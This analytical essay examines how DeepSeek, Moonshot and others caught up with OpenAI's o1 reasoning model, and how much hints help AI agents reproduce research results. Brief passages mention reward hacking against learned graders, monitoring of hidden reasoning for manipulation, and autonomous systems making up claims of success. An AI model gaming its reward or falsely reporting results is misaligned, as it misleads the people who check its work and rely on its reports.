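A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does a limited amount of calculation for each. If it has to answer a hard problem immediately, it can do little calculation first. A chain of thought lets it do more by writing out intermediate steps before the answer, reading the earlier steps as it writes each new one. By 2022 researchers knew that adding "let's think step by step" to a question could noticeably improve the answer.

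Models had picked up this habit from human writing, which seldom records wrong turns. With reinforcement learning, a model can learn from its own attempts, so nobody has to write out good reasoning for it to copy. The model tries a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. But the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, and a single grade on the final answer doesn't show which of the several thousand tokens before it helped.

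The online post *Here's something that confuses me about o1/o3* recalls countless discussions in 2022 and 2023 about combining the two, and asks why no competitor had tried it at a decent scale. Many laboratories were therefore already considering the approach before September 2024, but they didn't know whether it deserved a large investment.

### What OpenAI revealed and what it hid

OpenAI's announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), began with test results. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest American high school mathematicians, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems on average. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74 per cent. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83 per cent, and picking from 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93 per cent. On a set of difficult science questions, o1 did better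 than the experts with PhDs whom OpenAI had recruited. At first, OpenAI released only o1-preview, an earlier version that scored 44.6 per cent on the AIME, and a smaller model called o1-mini.

OpenAI described the method in general terms. It said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought, and that the training used data efficiently. It also said the model had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck.

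Two plots showed AIME accuracy rising with the amount of computing used, one for training and the other for thinking about each problem. In both, accuracy rose smoothly on a logarithmic scale of computing, where each doubling takes up the same distance. The computing axes had no numbers, so rivals could see that more computing kept helping but not how much OpenAI had used.

OpenAI published a few complete chains of thought as examples, but otherwise showed users only a summary that the model wrote. Its reasons included competitive advantage and a wish to monitor the unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation, which would work only if it didn't train the reasoning to be presentable. OpenAI also kept the algorithm, the training problems and the source of the rewards secret. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* noted that OpenAI had not specified how it selected the reasoning it trained on.

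Rivals therefore knew that a model like o1 could be built, and they knew part of the direction to take. They could also try the product themselves. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* notes that OpenAI had given early access to prominent people in the field, who published their views on where it worked and where it didn't.

### Who followed, and when

The table gives the share of AIME 2024 problems that each model solved with one attempt per problem, as its developer reported it.

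| Model | Public date | Days after o1-preview | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 44.6% |
| OpenAI o1 (results only; released in December) | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 74.4% |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi k0-math | 16 November 2024 | 65 | 83% of the best score of o1-mini |
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 | 52.5% |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 | 50.0% |
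| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 | 73.3% (version of 21 January 2025) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 79.8% |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 77.5% |

The AIME 2024 set has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and R1's lead over o1 is less than two problems. The exam had also been public since February 2024, so some of the problems may have been in the training data. Still, R1 and k1.5 did well in programming too. *KIMI K1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that k1.5 matched o1 in competitive programming, at the 94th percentile.

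Claims of catching up had started earlier. In October 2024 Moonshot updated its Kimi chatbot with a version that could supposedly "think and reflect". Jiang, in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot AI updates Kimi chatbot*, compared this to o1's advances, but much of the update was a better online search. Measuring the time to catch up by the first product likened to o1 would make the followers look faster than they were.

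Some large companies took longer. Anthropic released its first model with a long reasoning mode in February 2025, 165 days after o1-preview, and the Llama 4 models Meta released that April had no such mode.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek published R1's weights along with a paper on the method. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that had learned to predict text but had no further training. Chiao (2025), in *[译][论文] DeepSeek-R1*, a Chinese translation of the paper with notes, identifies the main novelty as skipping the usual next stage, in which a model imitates worked examples. DeepSeek went straight to reinforcement learning and called the result R1-Zero. Each round of training worked as follows:

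1. The model receives problems with checkable answers and writes 16 attempts at each, with the reasoning in a separate section before the answer.
2. Simple rules reward an attempt if the answer is right, or if the code passes its tests, and if it keeps to the format.
3. An algorithm compares each attempt with the others at the same problem, and adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.

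The algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each attempt it calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Older algorithms typically trained a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt was going. GRPO replaces that model with the group average, which saves memory and computation.

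If all 16 attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a problem 15.6 per cent of the time, which was V3-Base's average on the AIME, has a 93 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At 1 per cent, the chance is only 15 per cent. This explains much of why nobody used this method in 2022, when models could hardly ever solve hard problems.

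Over thousands of rounds, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its chains of thought grew longer without any instruction to that effect, and it learned strategies such as double-checking its answer, according to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*. It also mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek dealt with this in four further stages, again starting from V3-Base:

1. It trained the model on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning. According to the study notes of meteorcollector, these came from people and from R1-Zero.
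2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the resulting model write many solutions, kept about 600,000 good ones, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and trained V3-Base on all of them.
4. It ran reinforcement learning once more on a wider range of requests, with learned reward models for qualities that no rule can check.

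A longer version of the paper in *Nature* (September 2025) adds that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips, and R1 about 80 hours more. Together, these runs took less than two weeks of the 130 days. DeepSeek also had to find out what worked and finish V3-Base, which it released only in late December.

DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights. Their AIME scores barely improved, and the models repeated themselves as their answers got longer. The method worked only when DeepSeek moved to models of 32 billion weights and above. A laboratory that had never heard of o1 could reasonably have concluded from the small models that the method was bad, but one that had seen OpenAI's plots had good reason to blame the test instead. DeepSeek gives no dates for these trials, so we can't tell whether it knew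 about o1 when it ran them.

### Step-by-step rewards and tree search

DeepSeek's paper also describes two approaches that the company tried and dropped. One was a process reward model, a second model that grades each step of the reasoning instead of only the answer. In principle this solves the problem of a single mark at the end, but DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and harder to decide whether a given step is right. Automatic grading was unsatisfactory, and human grading was too slow at scale. A learned grader also invites reward hacking, where the model being trained finds text that scores well without being correct. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* quotes the paper's statement that, for this reason, DeepSeek did not use learned reward models in R1-Zero to grade either steps or answers.

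The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which helped the program AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players. The search explores many possible continuations, estimates how promising each is, and spends more time on the best. A Go position has at most a few hundred legal moves, but a language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at each step. DeepSeek therefore limited how far each branch could spread, which tended to trap the model in mediocre solutions. It also struggled to train the model that estimates which branches are promising. The paper says these failures don't prove that either approach is unworkable.

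Moonshot separately reached much the same position. It reports that k1.5 uses no tree search, no process reward model and no value function (a second model that GRPO also omits). R1 and k1.5 came out on the same day, as morluto notes, so neither company could have taken this approach from the other's paper.

The two recipes differ a good deal in detail. Moonshot had k1.5 imitate a small set of long reasoning examples before any reinforcement learning, and gave it problems in rising order of difficulty, with extra practice on those it often got wrong. To stop the answers from getting too long, it also adjusted the reward by

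length term = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

which meteorcollector sets out. The shortest of a group of attempts gains 0.5 if it is right, and the longest loses 0.5. A wrong attempt can lose by this term but never gain. DeepSeek had no such penalty in R1-Zero. That two quite different recipes worked suggests that a follower who has the right direction doesn't need to find one exact set of details.

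### Did rumours send followers the wrong way?

Reports about OpenAI's project had circulated for ten months before the company announced o1. According to Interconnects, the project was code-named Q* and then Strawberry. To many researchers, "Q*" suggested a combination of Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, and A*, a search algorithm. OpenAI had also published research in 2023 on rewarding individual reasoning steps. The rumours and the published research therefore suggested search and step-level rewards, the two approaches that DeepSeek later dropped.

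OpenAI's announcement didn't make clear which method it had used for o1. That same day, Van Doorn (2024) started a discussion titled *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* on a forum for computer-checked mathematics, and Jason Rute replied that the approach resembled the search and self-improvement of theorem-proving systems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought OpenAI had trained o1 on step-by-step reasoning written by people. *o1 a technical primer* treated four hypotheses as still open. In one, the model simply guesses and training keeps the correct guesses. The others involved step-by-step rewards, search, or examples of mistakes and their corrections.

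OpenAI's post may have encouraged the theory that o1 used search, since it reported a score achieved by picking among 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function. In December 2024, Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* argued that the theory was wrong and that o1's rewards came from checkable outcomes. A month later, R1 showed that such rewards were enough to reach o1's scores, though OpenAI has never published o1's full method.

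At least one group spent time on the more complicated route. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, set out to replicate o1 in public as soon as OpenAI announced it. In their first report, that October, they built trees of reasoning steps, used a reward model to judge the steps, and turned paths through the trees into long training examples that included mistakes and corrections. Their model scored about 8 percentage points higher on a standard mathematics test after training on 327 of these examples than after ordinary training, but it still wasn't close to o1.

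Rumour doesn't fully explain DeepSeek's detours into rewarding individual steps and tree search, which were sensible extensions of methods that had worked for the company. In its February 2024 paper introducing GRPO, rewarding individual steps worked better than rewarding only the answer. In August 2024, a month before o1, DeepSeek published a theorem-proving system that used tree search.

In the simple model, finding the right one of four equally likely approaches takes 2.5 tests on average if the tests are accurate. A hint that named the right approach would save 1.5 tests, which is only three weeks if each test takes two weeks. The hint would have helped more at a laboratory that tested on small models, where even the right approach looked like a failure.

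### Was the work already under way?

By September 2024 DeepSeek had most of the parts of the method it would use to train R1-Zero. In February it had used GRPO to raise a 7-billion-weight model's score on a standard mathematics test from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. The theorem prover it released in August learned from a program that accepted or rejected each proof, much as R1-Zero later learned from whether its final answers were correct.

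After R1 came out, Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek on X and wrote that it had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. This is significant testimony because it comes from a competitor. But Chen was judging from DeepSeek's paper, and "independently" can mean that DeepSeek worked out the details without OpenAI's help. DeepSeek could have done that and still chosen its direction because OpenAI had announced o1.

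An improvement of five points is also much smaller than R1-Zero's 55. The February paper found that reinforcement learning made the model give its best answers more consistently but did little to widen the range of problems it could solve. Anyone who took that result at face value would have expected modest gains from more reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's plots gave a reason to expect much larger ones.

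Moonshot's report says that earlier published work on reinforcement learning for language models had not produced competitive results, so there was no successful published method to copy. KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid but priorities are shifting says Moonshot AI founder* quotes Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, as confident that reinforcement learning would work and that the main issue was how to tune the model. His confidence presumably came more easily because OpenAI had already succeeded with o1.

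### Training on o1's answers

A follower can also skip much of the search by distillation, in this case by training a model to imitate o1's solutions. The second *O1 Replication Journey* report tested this in November 2024. The researchers had o1 write tens of thousands of long solutions to difficult problems, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open model from Alibaba, to imitate them without reinforcement learning. The trained model solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini in the same tests.

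A margin of one problem means little, and OpenAI's own figure for o1-preview works out to 13.4 problems. But the group had matched o1-preview within eleven weeks of its release, using a very simple method. The researchers warned that other teams might be doing the same without saying so, and that a model trained this way can't be expected to perform much better than its teacher.

OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distilling its models, and in January 2025 it told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence, which it did not publish at the time. During the peer review of its *Nature* paper, DeepSeek responded that it had not trained R1 to copy reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that it had trained V3-Base on web pages, some of which contained text generated by those models.

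To check whether such text could explain the result, DeepSeek applied R1-Zero's method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 was public. Its AIME score reached about 22 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for Alibaba's fully trained version. The base model couldn't have learned o1's reasoning from the web, so the method evidently works without it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, told *Nature* that he couldn't be completely sure about R1's training data, but he thought other laboratories' replications made it likely that DeepSeek's recipe was good enough on its own.

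OpenAI also hid o1's reasoning, which other results from DeepSeek suggest made it less useful for training other models. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored 72.6 per cent on the AIME after DeepSeek trained it on R1's full reasoning, while the same base model reached only 47.0 per cent through reinforcement learning. Another project, s1, needed just 1,000 examples, which in its first version came from Google's thinking model, which showed users its reasoning. If o1 had also shown its reasoning, other developers could probably have caught up faster by copying it, while learning less about how to produce such reasoning themselves.

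Distillation has continued since. Gwern's *'DeepSeek' directory* lists a 2026 post in which Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million conversations with its models. The accusation makes it more plausible that followers used o1's answers too, but it isn't evidence about how DeepSeek trained R1. Microsoft AI (2026), however, reports that it trained a reasoning model from scratch without distilling other companies' models, and that the result is competitive with models of similar size. Microsoft could by then read DeepSeek's and Moonshot's papers.

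### What o1 changed inside other laboratories

Flood Sung, a researcher at Moonshot, gave a frank account of the decision in a January 2025 essay on the Chinese site Zhihu. He wrote that more than a year earlier, his colleague Zhou Xinyu had trained a very small model to do arithmetic with numbers dozens of digits long by having it write out every step. This worked strikingly well, but Moonshot focused on letting Kimi read long documents instead, because long outputs were slow and expensive. After o1 came out, the company decided that performance mattered more than cost, which would fall anyway, and that it had to build a similar model.

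Moonshot had the idea and a small demonstration of it for over a year, but did little with either until OpenAI showed how well the idea could work. Sung also said he studied public talks by the OpenAI researchers Noam Brown and Hyung Won Chung for clues. He concluded from them that a model should be free to search in its own way, without a human-designed structure, which made him sceptical of tree search and step-by-step rewards. Moonshot therefore got hints about direction from OpenAI's staff as well as from its announcement.

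Brown tells a similar story about a different laboratory. In the interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he recalls someone who left OpenAI for a competitor after the discovery but before the announcement. This person had direction knowledge from the inside, and probably more, but later told Brown that they hadn't thought the Strawberry models were a very big deal. A leak of the method alone might have had surprisingly little effect.

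These are two people's recollections, and Sung was writing to promote a new model, but the dates fit what they describe. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google released their first reasoning models within 33 days of one another, after the idea had been common knowledge for about two years. If each had picked its date at random from a two-year period, the chance of all four falling within 33 days would be about 1 in 2,800. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the comparison includes only companies that released quickly.

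News of o1 may not be the only reason the laboratories converged on the same method. They all had much stronger base models in late 2024 than in 2022, and GRPO's arithmetic shows why reinforcement learning would start to work for all of them at about the same time. Competitors also hurry their releases after one of them goes first. Whatever the mix of causes, the approach had become hard for a laboratory to ignore by December 2024. Irpan (2024), in *late o1 thoughts*, wrote that every serious researcher who believed in scaling must have tried it since o1's release.

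Cottier estimated the months saved for GPT-3, but nobody has done the same for the o1 announcement. The saving could be large for Moonshot, since nothing in Sung's account suggests that the company was about to change its mind. It was probably smaller for DeepSeek, which was already using reinforcement learning on mathematics and could not have trained R1 in its final form before V3-Base was ready. The timing of later followers can't be used to estimate the announcement's effect, because from 20 January 2025 they had two published recipes to work from.

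## What a hint is worth to an automated researcher

A laboratory can run the same experiment on an AI agent, including a checkpoint restored after a rollback, with and without a hint. Nobody can do this for Moonshot, because it would mean rerunning the autumn of 2024 without OpenAI's announcement of o1.

### Hints for training a small model faster

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind on AI research. Its tasks come from the NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition to train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3, in 21 successive records. In each task, an agent receives the code for one record and tries to match the speed of the next. The 21 records give 20 such steps, but one came purely from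 a software upgrade and was excluded, leaving 19 tasks.

The score is the share of the human improvement that the agent recovers:

share recovered = (old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − new record's time)

If the old record was 10 minutes and the new one is 8, an agent that gets down to 9.2 minutes has recovered 40 per cent of the improvement.

Some agents got no hint. Others got one or more of these:

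- a text description of what changed and why it helped
- pseudocode, which sets out the logic of the change in steps but leaves out the working code
- a "mini-paper", which summarizes the change in the style of a research article.

The text description is mostly direction knowledge, although it is more specific than anything OpenAI said about o1. The pseudocode gives much of the recipe, and the mini-paper resembles what rivals get when a laboratory publishes its method. None of the hints gives existence knowledge alone. Without a hint, the agent is told to reach the target accuracy in the shortest possible time, but not that somebody has already written a faster version. An agent that gets the text description gains existence and direction knowledge together, so the benchmark can't separate them.

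Zhao and colleagues tested four models with five search methods, such as writing many independent attempts or repeatedly improving the best one. With three repeats of each experiment, there were 6,840 runs of about ten hours each. Without hints, every agent recovered less than 20 per cent of the human speed-up on average. The table shows the results with hints, averaged over the five search methods.

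| Model | Text description | Pseudocode | Mini-paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 20% | 41% | 16% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7% | 13% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 19% | 18% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9% | 13% | 18% | 23% |

The text description barely helped any of these agents. Pseudocode helped o3-mini a great deal, but adding the other two hints lowered its average. R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it attempted complicated changes and wrote code that didn't work. Without a hint, it often left the code almost unchanged, which was unlikely to break it.

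The best combination of model, search method and hints recovered only 46 per cent of the speed-up, even though the agent had been given the idea three times. Later records, which involve more complex changes, were harder to reproduce. One depended on FlexAttention, a software module that may have come out after two of the models finished training. When Zhao and colleagues gave those two models an explanation of the module with examples, the models' scores on that record fell slightly.

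In another test, o3-mini built on its own earlier reconstructions instead of starting each task from the human code. With all three hints, it recovered about 60 per cent of the first improvement and about 20 per cent of the second, and by the third it recovered nothing. A laboratory that lost its code in a rollback would face the same difficulty, because it would have to build each step on its own reconstruction of the previous one.

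Some of the models may have seen the later records during training, which would raise their no-hint scores and make the hints look less valuable. A restored checkpoint would give a cleaner comparison because its weights predate the discovery.

### Newer agents

These models date from early 2025, and agents have improved a lot since. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best score on MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions, rose from 17 per cent in October 2024 to 64 per cent in February 2026. An agent that writes better training code should also be better at turning a description into working code, though MLE-bench doesn't test reproduction.

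PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. The best agent in the first round of tests scored 21 per cent. This fits the speedrun results from the same period, since agents left most of the work undone even when they had the full paper.

If newer agents can carry out most experiments without help, their harder task will be choosing which ones to run. Knowing which direction to pursue should then help them more than it helped o3-mini.

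It won't keep becoming more valuable as agents improve, however. Suppose an agent can carry out the right idea with probability e, and would have found that idea unaided with probability f. It succeeds with probability e if somebody names the idea and e × f if nobody does, so

gain from the hint = e × (1 − f)

Here are three invented agents:

| Agent | Can carry it out (e) | Finds it unaided (f) | Gain from the hint |
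|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 5% | 19 points |
| Middling | 80% | 20% | 64 points |
| Strong | 98% | 90% | 10 points |

A hint is of little use to an agent that is too weak to act on it or so strong that it hardly needs it. The 2025 speedrun agents were close to the first row of the table. Nobody appears to have repeated the hint comparison with 2026 models, so we don't know how far down the table agents have moved since then.

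### Predicting which ideas will work

An agent can also find the right idea sooner if it can guess which candidates are promising before testing them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can make such guesses by showing them two research ideas with the same goal and asking which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Frontier models such as o3 did no better than chance, even with a tool that looked up related papers.

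A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues trained on about 6,000 such pairs did much better, choosing correctly 77 per cent of the time. On a subset about language processing, it scored 64 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for human experts. It also scored 64 per cent on new, unpublished ideas, for which it could not have learned the answers from the literature.

The simple model of search shows what such accuracy is worth. Suppose exactly one of 20 approaches works, and a predictor ranks the working approach above any given one of the others with probability q. The follower tests them in the predicted order and needs on average

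1 + 19 × (1 − q) tests

This gives an average of 10.5 tests for a follower who chooses by coin toss, 7.8 for one whose predictions are 64 per cent accurate, and 5.4 for one at 77 per cent. A hint that names the right approach cuts the search to one test in every case, so it saves 9.5, 6.8 and 4.4 tests respectively. A direction hint would therefore keep nearly half its value even for a follower whose predictor beats human experts.

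Wen and colleagues compared ideas that had mostly reached publication. An automated researcher has to pick a few useful changes out of hundreds that do little or nothing, and these may be harder to rank. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models with special training can match or beat frontier models at this kind of forecast. It covers only language processing and doesn't measure how much the forecasts would speed up research.

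### A disproof that an older model could reproduce

Mathematics offers better tests of how much it helps to know that a solution exists, because a laboratory can announce that it has solved a problem before anyone else sees the solution. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős found that a square grid gives slightly more than n pairs and conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, but the model found one that does.

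Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, checked and simplified the proof, and each of the nine mathematicians then commented on it. Timothy Gowers used his comment to propose a way of measuring how hard a proof is to find, by asking how long a hint an expert would need. If the hint takes k bits, and the expert then needs time t to complete the proof, the difficulty is roughly

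2^k + t

The first term is there because an expert with no hint could try every possible hint of that length. For example, naming one of 20 equally likely approaches takes about 4.3 bits, and an expert without that hint could try all 2^4.3, or about 20, approaches.

Gowers's first hint for this problem would be to look for a counterexample. The hint takes one bit to state, since the only alternative is to look for a proof, but he argues that it is worth more because hardly anyone expected the conjecture to be false. He had thought about the problem a little and never considered trying to disprove it. For somebody who gave a counterexample a 5 per cent chance, learning that one exists provides 4.3 bits of information, as much as being told which of 20 equally likely approaches to take.

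Another of the nine, Melanie Matchett Wood, believes that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample a month earlier if somebody had assembled them to look for one. She adds that without the AI's claimed proof, nobody had a particular reason to do that. If she is right, this is nearly a pure case of existence knowledge, because the experts already knew the mathematics they needed and lacked only a reason to start.

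Jacob Tsimerman's experience makes that less certain. He had briefly tried to build a counterexample using number fields (extensions of the rational numbers) of limited complexity. The solution lets the complexity grow without limit. This idea had occurred to Tsimerman, but he found it daunting and knew that such attempts often fail. He had much of the right idea but didn't know that a counterexample existed. Knowing that might have persuaded him to continue, though he warns that the construction is intimidating even for someone who understands what is going on.

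Soon after the announcement, the mathematician Xiao Ma got GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already publicly available, to reproduce the disproof. Erik Hoel, who read the transcript, writes in The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* that Ma told the model a disproof was already known, asked for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to develop one. Hoel compares telling the model that a disproof existed to giving Dumbo the feather he believes he needs to fly, and suggests that the new model's main advance may have been that it didn't need this hint.

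That would be an uncomfortable result for a rollback, because it would mean that one sentence can make up for much of the difference between an older model and its successor. But the sentence contained more than existence knowledge, because "a disproof is known" also rules out looking for a proof. Ma's choice of which idea to develop may have given away more of the direction. People also rarely publish their failed attempts, and there was no comparison run without the hint. The closest thing to one is a comment in the forum thread *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* by a user who had recently tried GPT-5.5 Pro on the problem and stopped because it made so many mistakes. We don't know how the user's prompts or effort compared with Ma's.

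*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a second rediscovery, by a system of many cooperating agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system worked on the same problem without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, carrying forward its partial results and failed attempts, it produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's solution. The developers picked the problem after OpenAI had solved it, so their choice already reflected the knowledge that a solution existed, regardless of what they told the agents.

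OpenAI's own model evidently didn't need Gowers's first hint. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, notes that the model spent most of its recorded reasoning trying to build a counterexample. The model was closer to the strong agent in the table on this problem.

### A rumour about the Millennium problems

In September 2026 a rumour started a much larger search. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that the company's researchers heard on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. They immediately set a new internal model to work on all the unsolved ones. About 88 hours after the first agents started, the model had produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time.

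The rumour was wrong. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, which isn't one of the seven. A mistaken belief was enough to start a project that succeeded, as with Frisch and Peierls's low estimate of the uranium needed for a bomb. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the decision: "We were curious if ours could do it too."

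This is good evidence that knowing a result exists can trigger a search, but poor evidence of how much time that knowledge saves. OpenAI had been training the model only since 28 August and was impressed by its results, so it would probably have tried famous problems soon anyway. Buckmaster has also questioned whether OpenAI followed a direction it had learned of from his and Alpöge's work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release and that the proofs differ significantly, though it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If any of the direction did reach OpenAI, the 88 hours can't be attributed to the rumour alone.

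Two of the four versions of the official Navier–Stokes problem ask for a proof that the fluid always behaves smoothly, and the other two ask for a proof that it can break down. OpenAI gave the two kinds to separate groups of agents, so a hint about which was true would have saved computing but little time. The project also produced a signal of its own when about 100 agents solved a version of the problem without viscosity in some 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. The group that succeeded had around 10,000 agents.

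Few followers could afford this. OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, including about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. Willison asks whether knowing that an unpublished solution exists is now enough to prompt spending on this scale. He compares it with computer security, where Anil Madhavapeddy has observed that a rumour of a bug can be enough for someone to find it, because anyone who hears the rumour can send agents to look.

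### Whether the model believes the hint

An older model may not accept a claim that its successor has solved a problem. In July 2026 Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an open problem since 1939 about when a map built from polynomials can be reversed. Fortune (2026) reports that the result had been verified by the next morning in London. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found one and asked for a source.

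A restored checkpoint could likewise dismiss news of a capability that was out of reach when its training ended, and the hint may then have as little effect as the British report had in Moscow in 1941.

A hint works better, though not always, when it includes evidence the model can check. minimaxir (2026) showed the Jacobian counterexample to 14 models without web access. It consists of three short formulas and three points that the formulas send to the same place, so checking it takes only algebra. Seven models confirmed it, five wrongly rejected it, one ran out of space, and one responded with a request for more information. The results were similar when minimaxir claimed that a cat had typed the formulas by walking on the keyboard. The models seem to have relied more on their own calculations than on who made the claim, but a model told only that a solution exists has nothing to calculate.

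### The experiment that is missing

Apparently no one has published an experiment that compares a model told only that a problem has been solved with the same model not told this. First Proof, a set of research problems, comes close to providing half of that comparison. The people who set the problems had already solved them, so everyone who attempted them knew that solutions existed. OpenAI believes that at least five of its attempts, submitted in February 2026, are probably correct. The other half would be attempts at the same problems by a model that didn't know they had been solved.

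Telling a model that somebody has solved a famous problem may help by encouraging it, so that it doesn't treat the problem as hopeless. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* quotes an expert who says that most of the successful prompt was there to get the model to put in the necessary effort. A laboratory could get the benefit of encouragement without any knowledge from the earlier run, just by telling the model to keep trying.

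A fair test would use problems that people solved after the model's training ended, with the internet switched off, and give each problem to fresh copies of the model in five versions:

| Version | What the model receives besides the problem |
|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing |
| Encouragement | An instruction to work hard and not give up |
| Existence | The encouragement, and a true statement that somebody has solved the problem |
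| Direction | The above, and the general approach |
| Recipe | The above, and a detailed outline of the method |

The difference between the second and third versions would measure the value of existence knowledge. The model would have to be free to stop or switch to another problem, since existence knowledge helps mainly by making followers start and keeping them from quitting. The speedrun benchmark fixes the number of attempts in advance, which would hide much of that effect. Experimenters could also tell some copies of the model that an unsolved problem had been solved, to see how much work a false rumour wastes.

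This experiment would need many problems. If the model solves 20 per cent with encouragement alone and 30 per cent when it knows that a solution exists, a standard test needs about 290 problems in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Giving both groups the same problems should reduce that number. The problems could come from the public collection of conjectures from research papers in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which tested GPT models on a random sample of 200. Experts did not verify the models' answers in that study, but they would have to in this experiment. A model that believes a proof exists might be more inclined to claim that it has found one, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions that reviewers have found made-up claims in papers by autonomous systems.

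The speedrun needs only a small change to test whether knowing that a result is achievable helps an agent do AI research. The experimenters could add a sentence to the no-hint instructions saying that somebody has already cut the training time from, say, 10 minutes to 8, and let the agent decide when to stop. The existing code checks the result automatically, so nobody would have to judge whether the agent had succeeded.

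## Dividing a research run's cost between search and execution

A hint can spare an agent some experiments, but the agent still has to train the model. What the hint is worth therefore depends on how a run's cost divides between search (finding out what works) and execution (carrying it out). The share that a piece of knowledge saves is

share saved = (full cost − cost with that knowledge) / full cost

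In a hypothetical research run, agents carry out 1,000 experiments that each use 1 unit of computing. They keep 20 of the changes they tested and apply them in a final training run that uses 250 units.

| What the follower knows | Experiments | Final run | Total | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it worked | 1,000 | 250 | 1,250 | 0% |
| The family of approaches | 200 | 250 | 450 | 64% |
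| The list of 20 changes | 20 | 250 | 270 | 78% |

A follower that has the list tests each of the 20 changes once, to check that the change works in its own code. A follower that knows only the family of approaches tests the 200 candidates in that family. A follower that knows only that the run succeeded saves nothing on a search it would have finished anyway, although that knowledge may determine whether it searches at all. Search made up 80 per cent of the cost, so no follower can save more than that.

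The savings in time can be far smaller. If the agents ran their experiments in parallel and finished in 10 days, and the final run took 90 days, even the full list saves at most 10 per cent of the time. If they ran the same number of experiments but had to find the gains in order, in ten rounds of 10 days each, the list could save up to 100 days out of 190, or 53 per cent.

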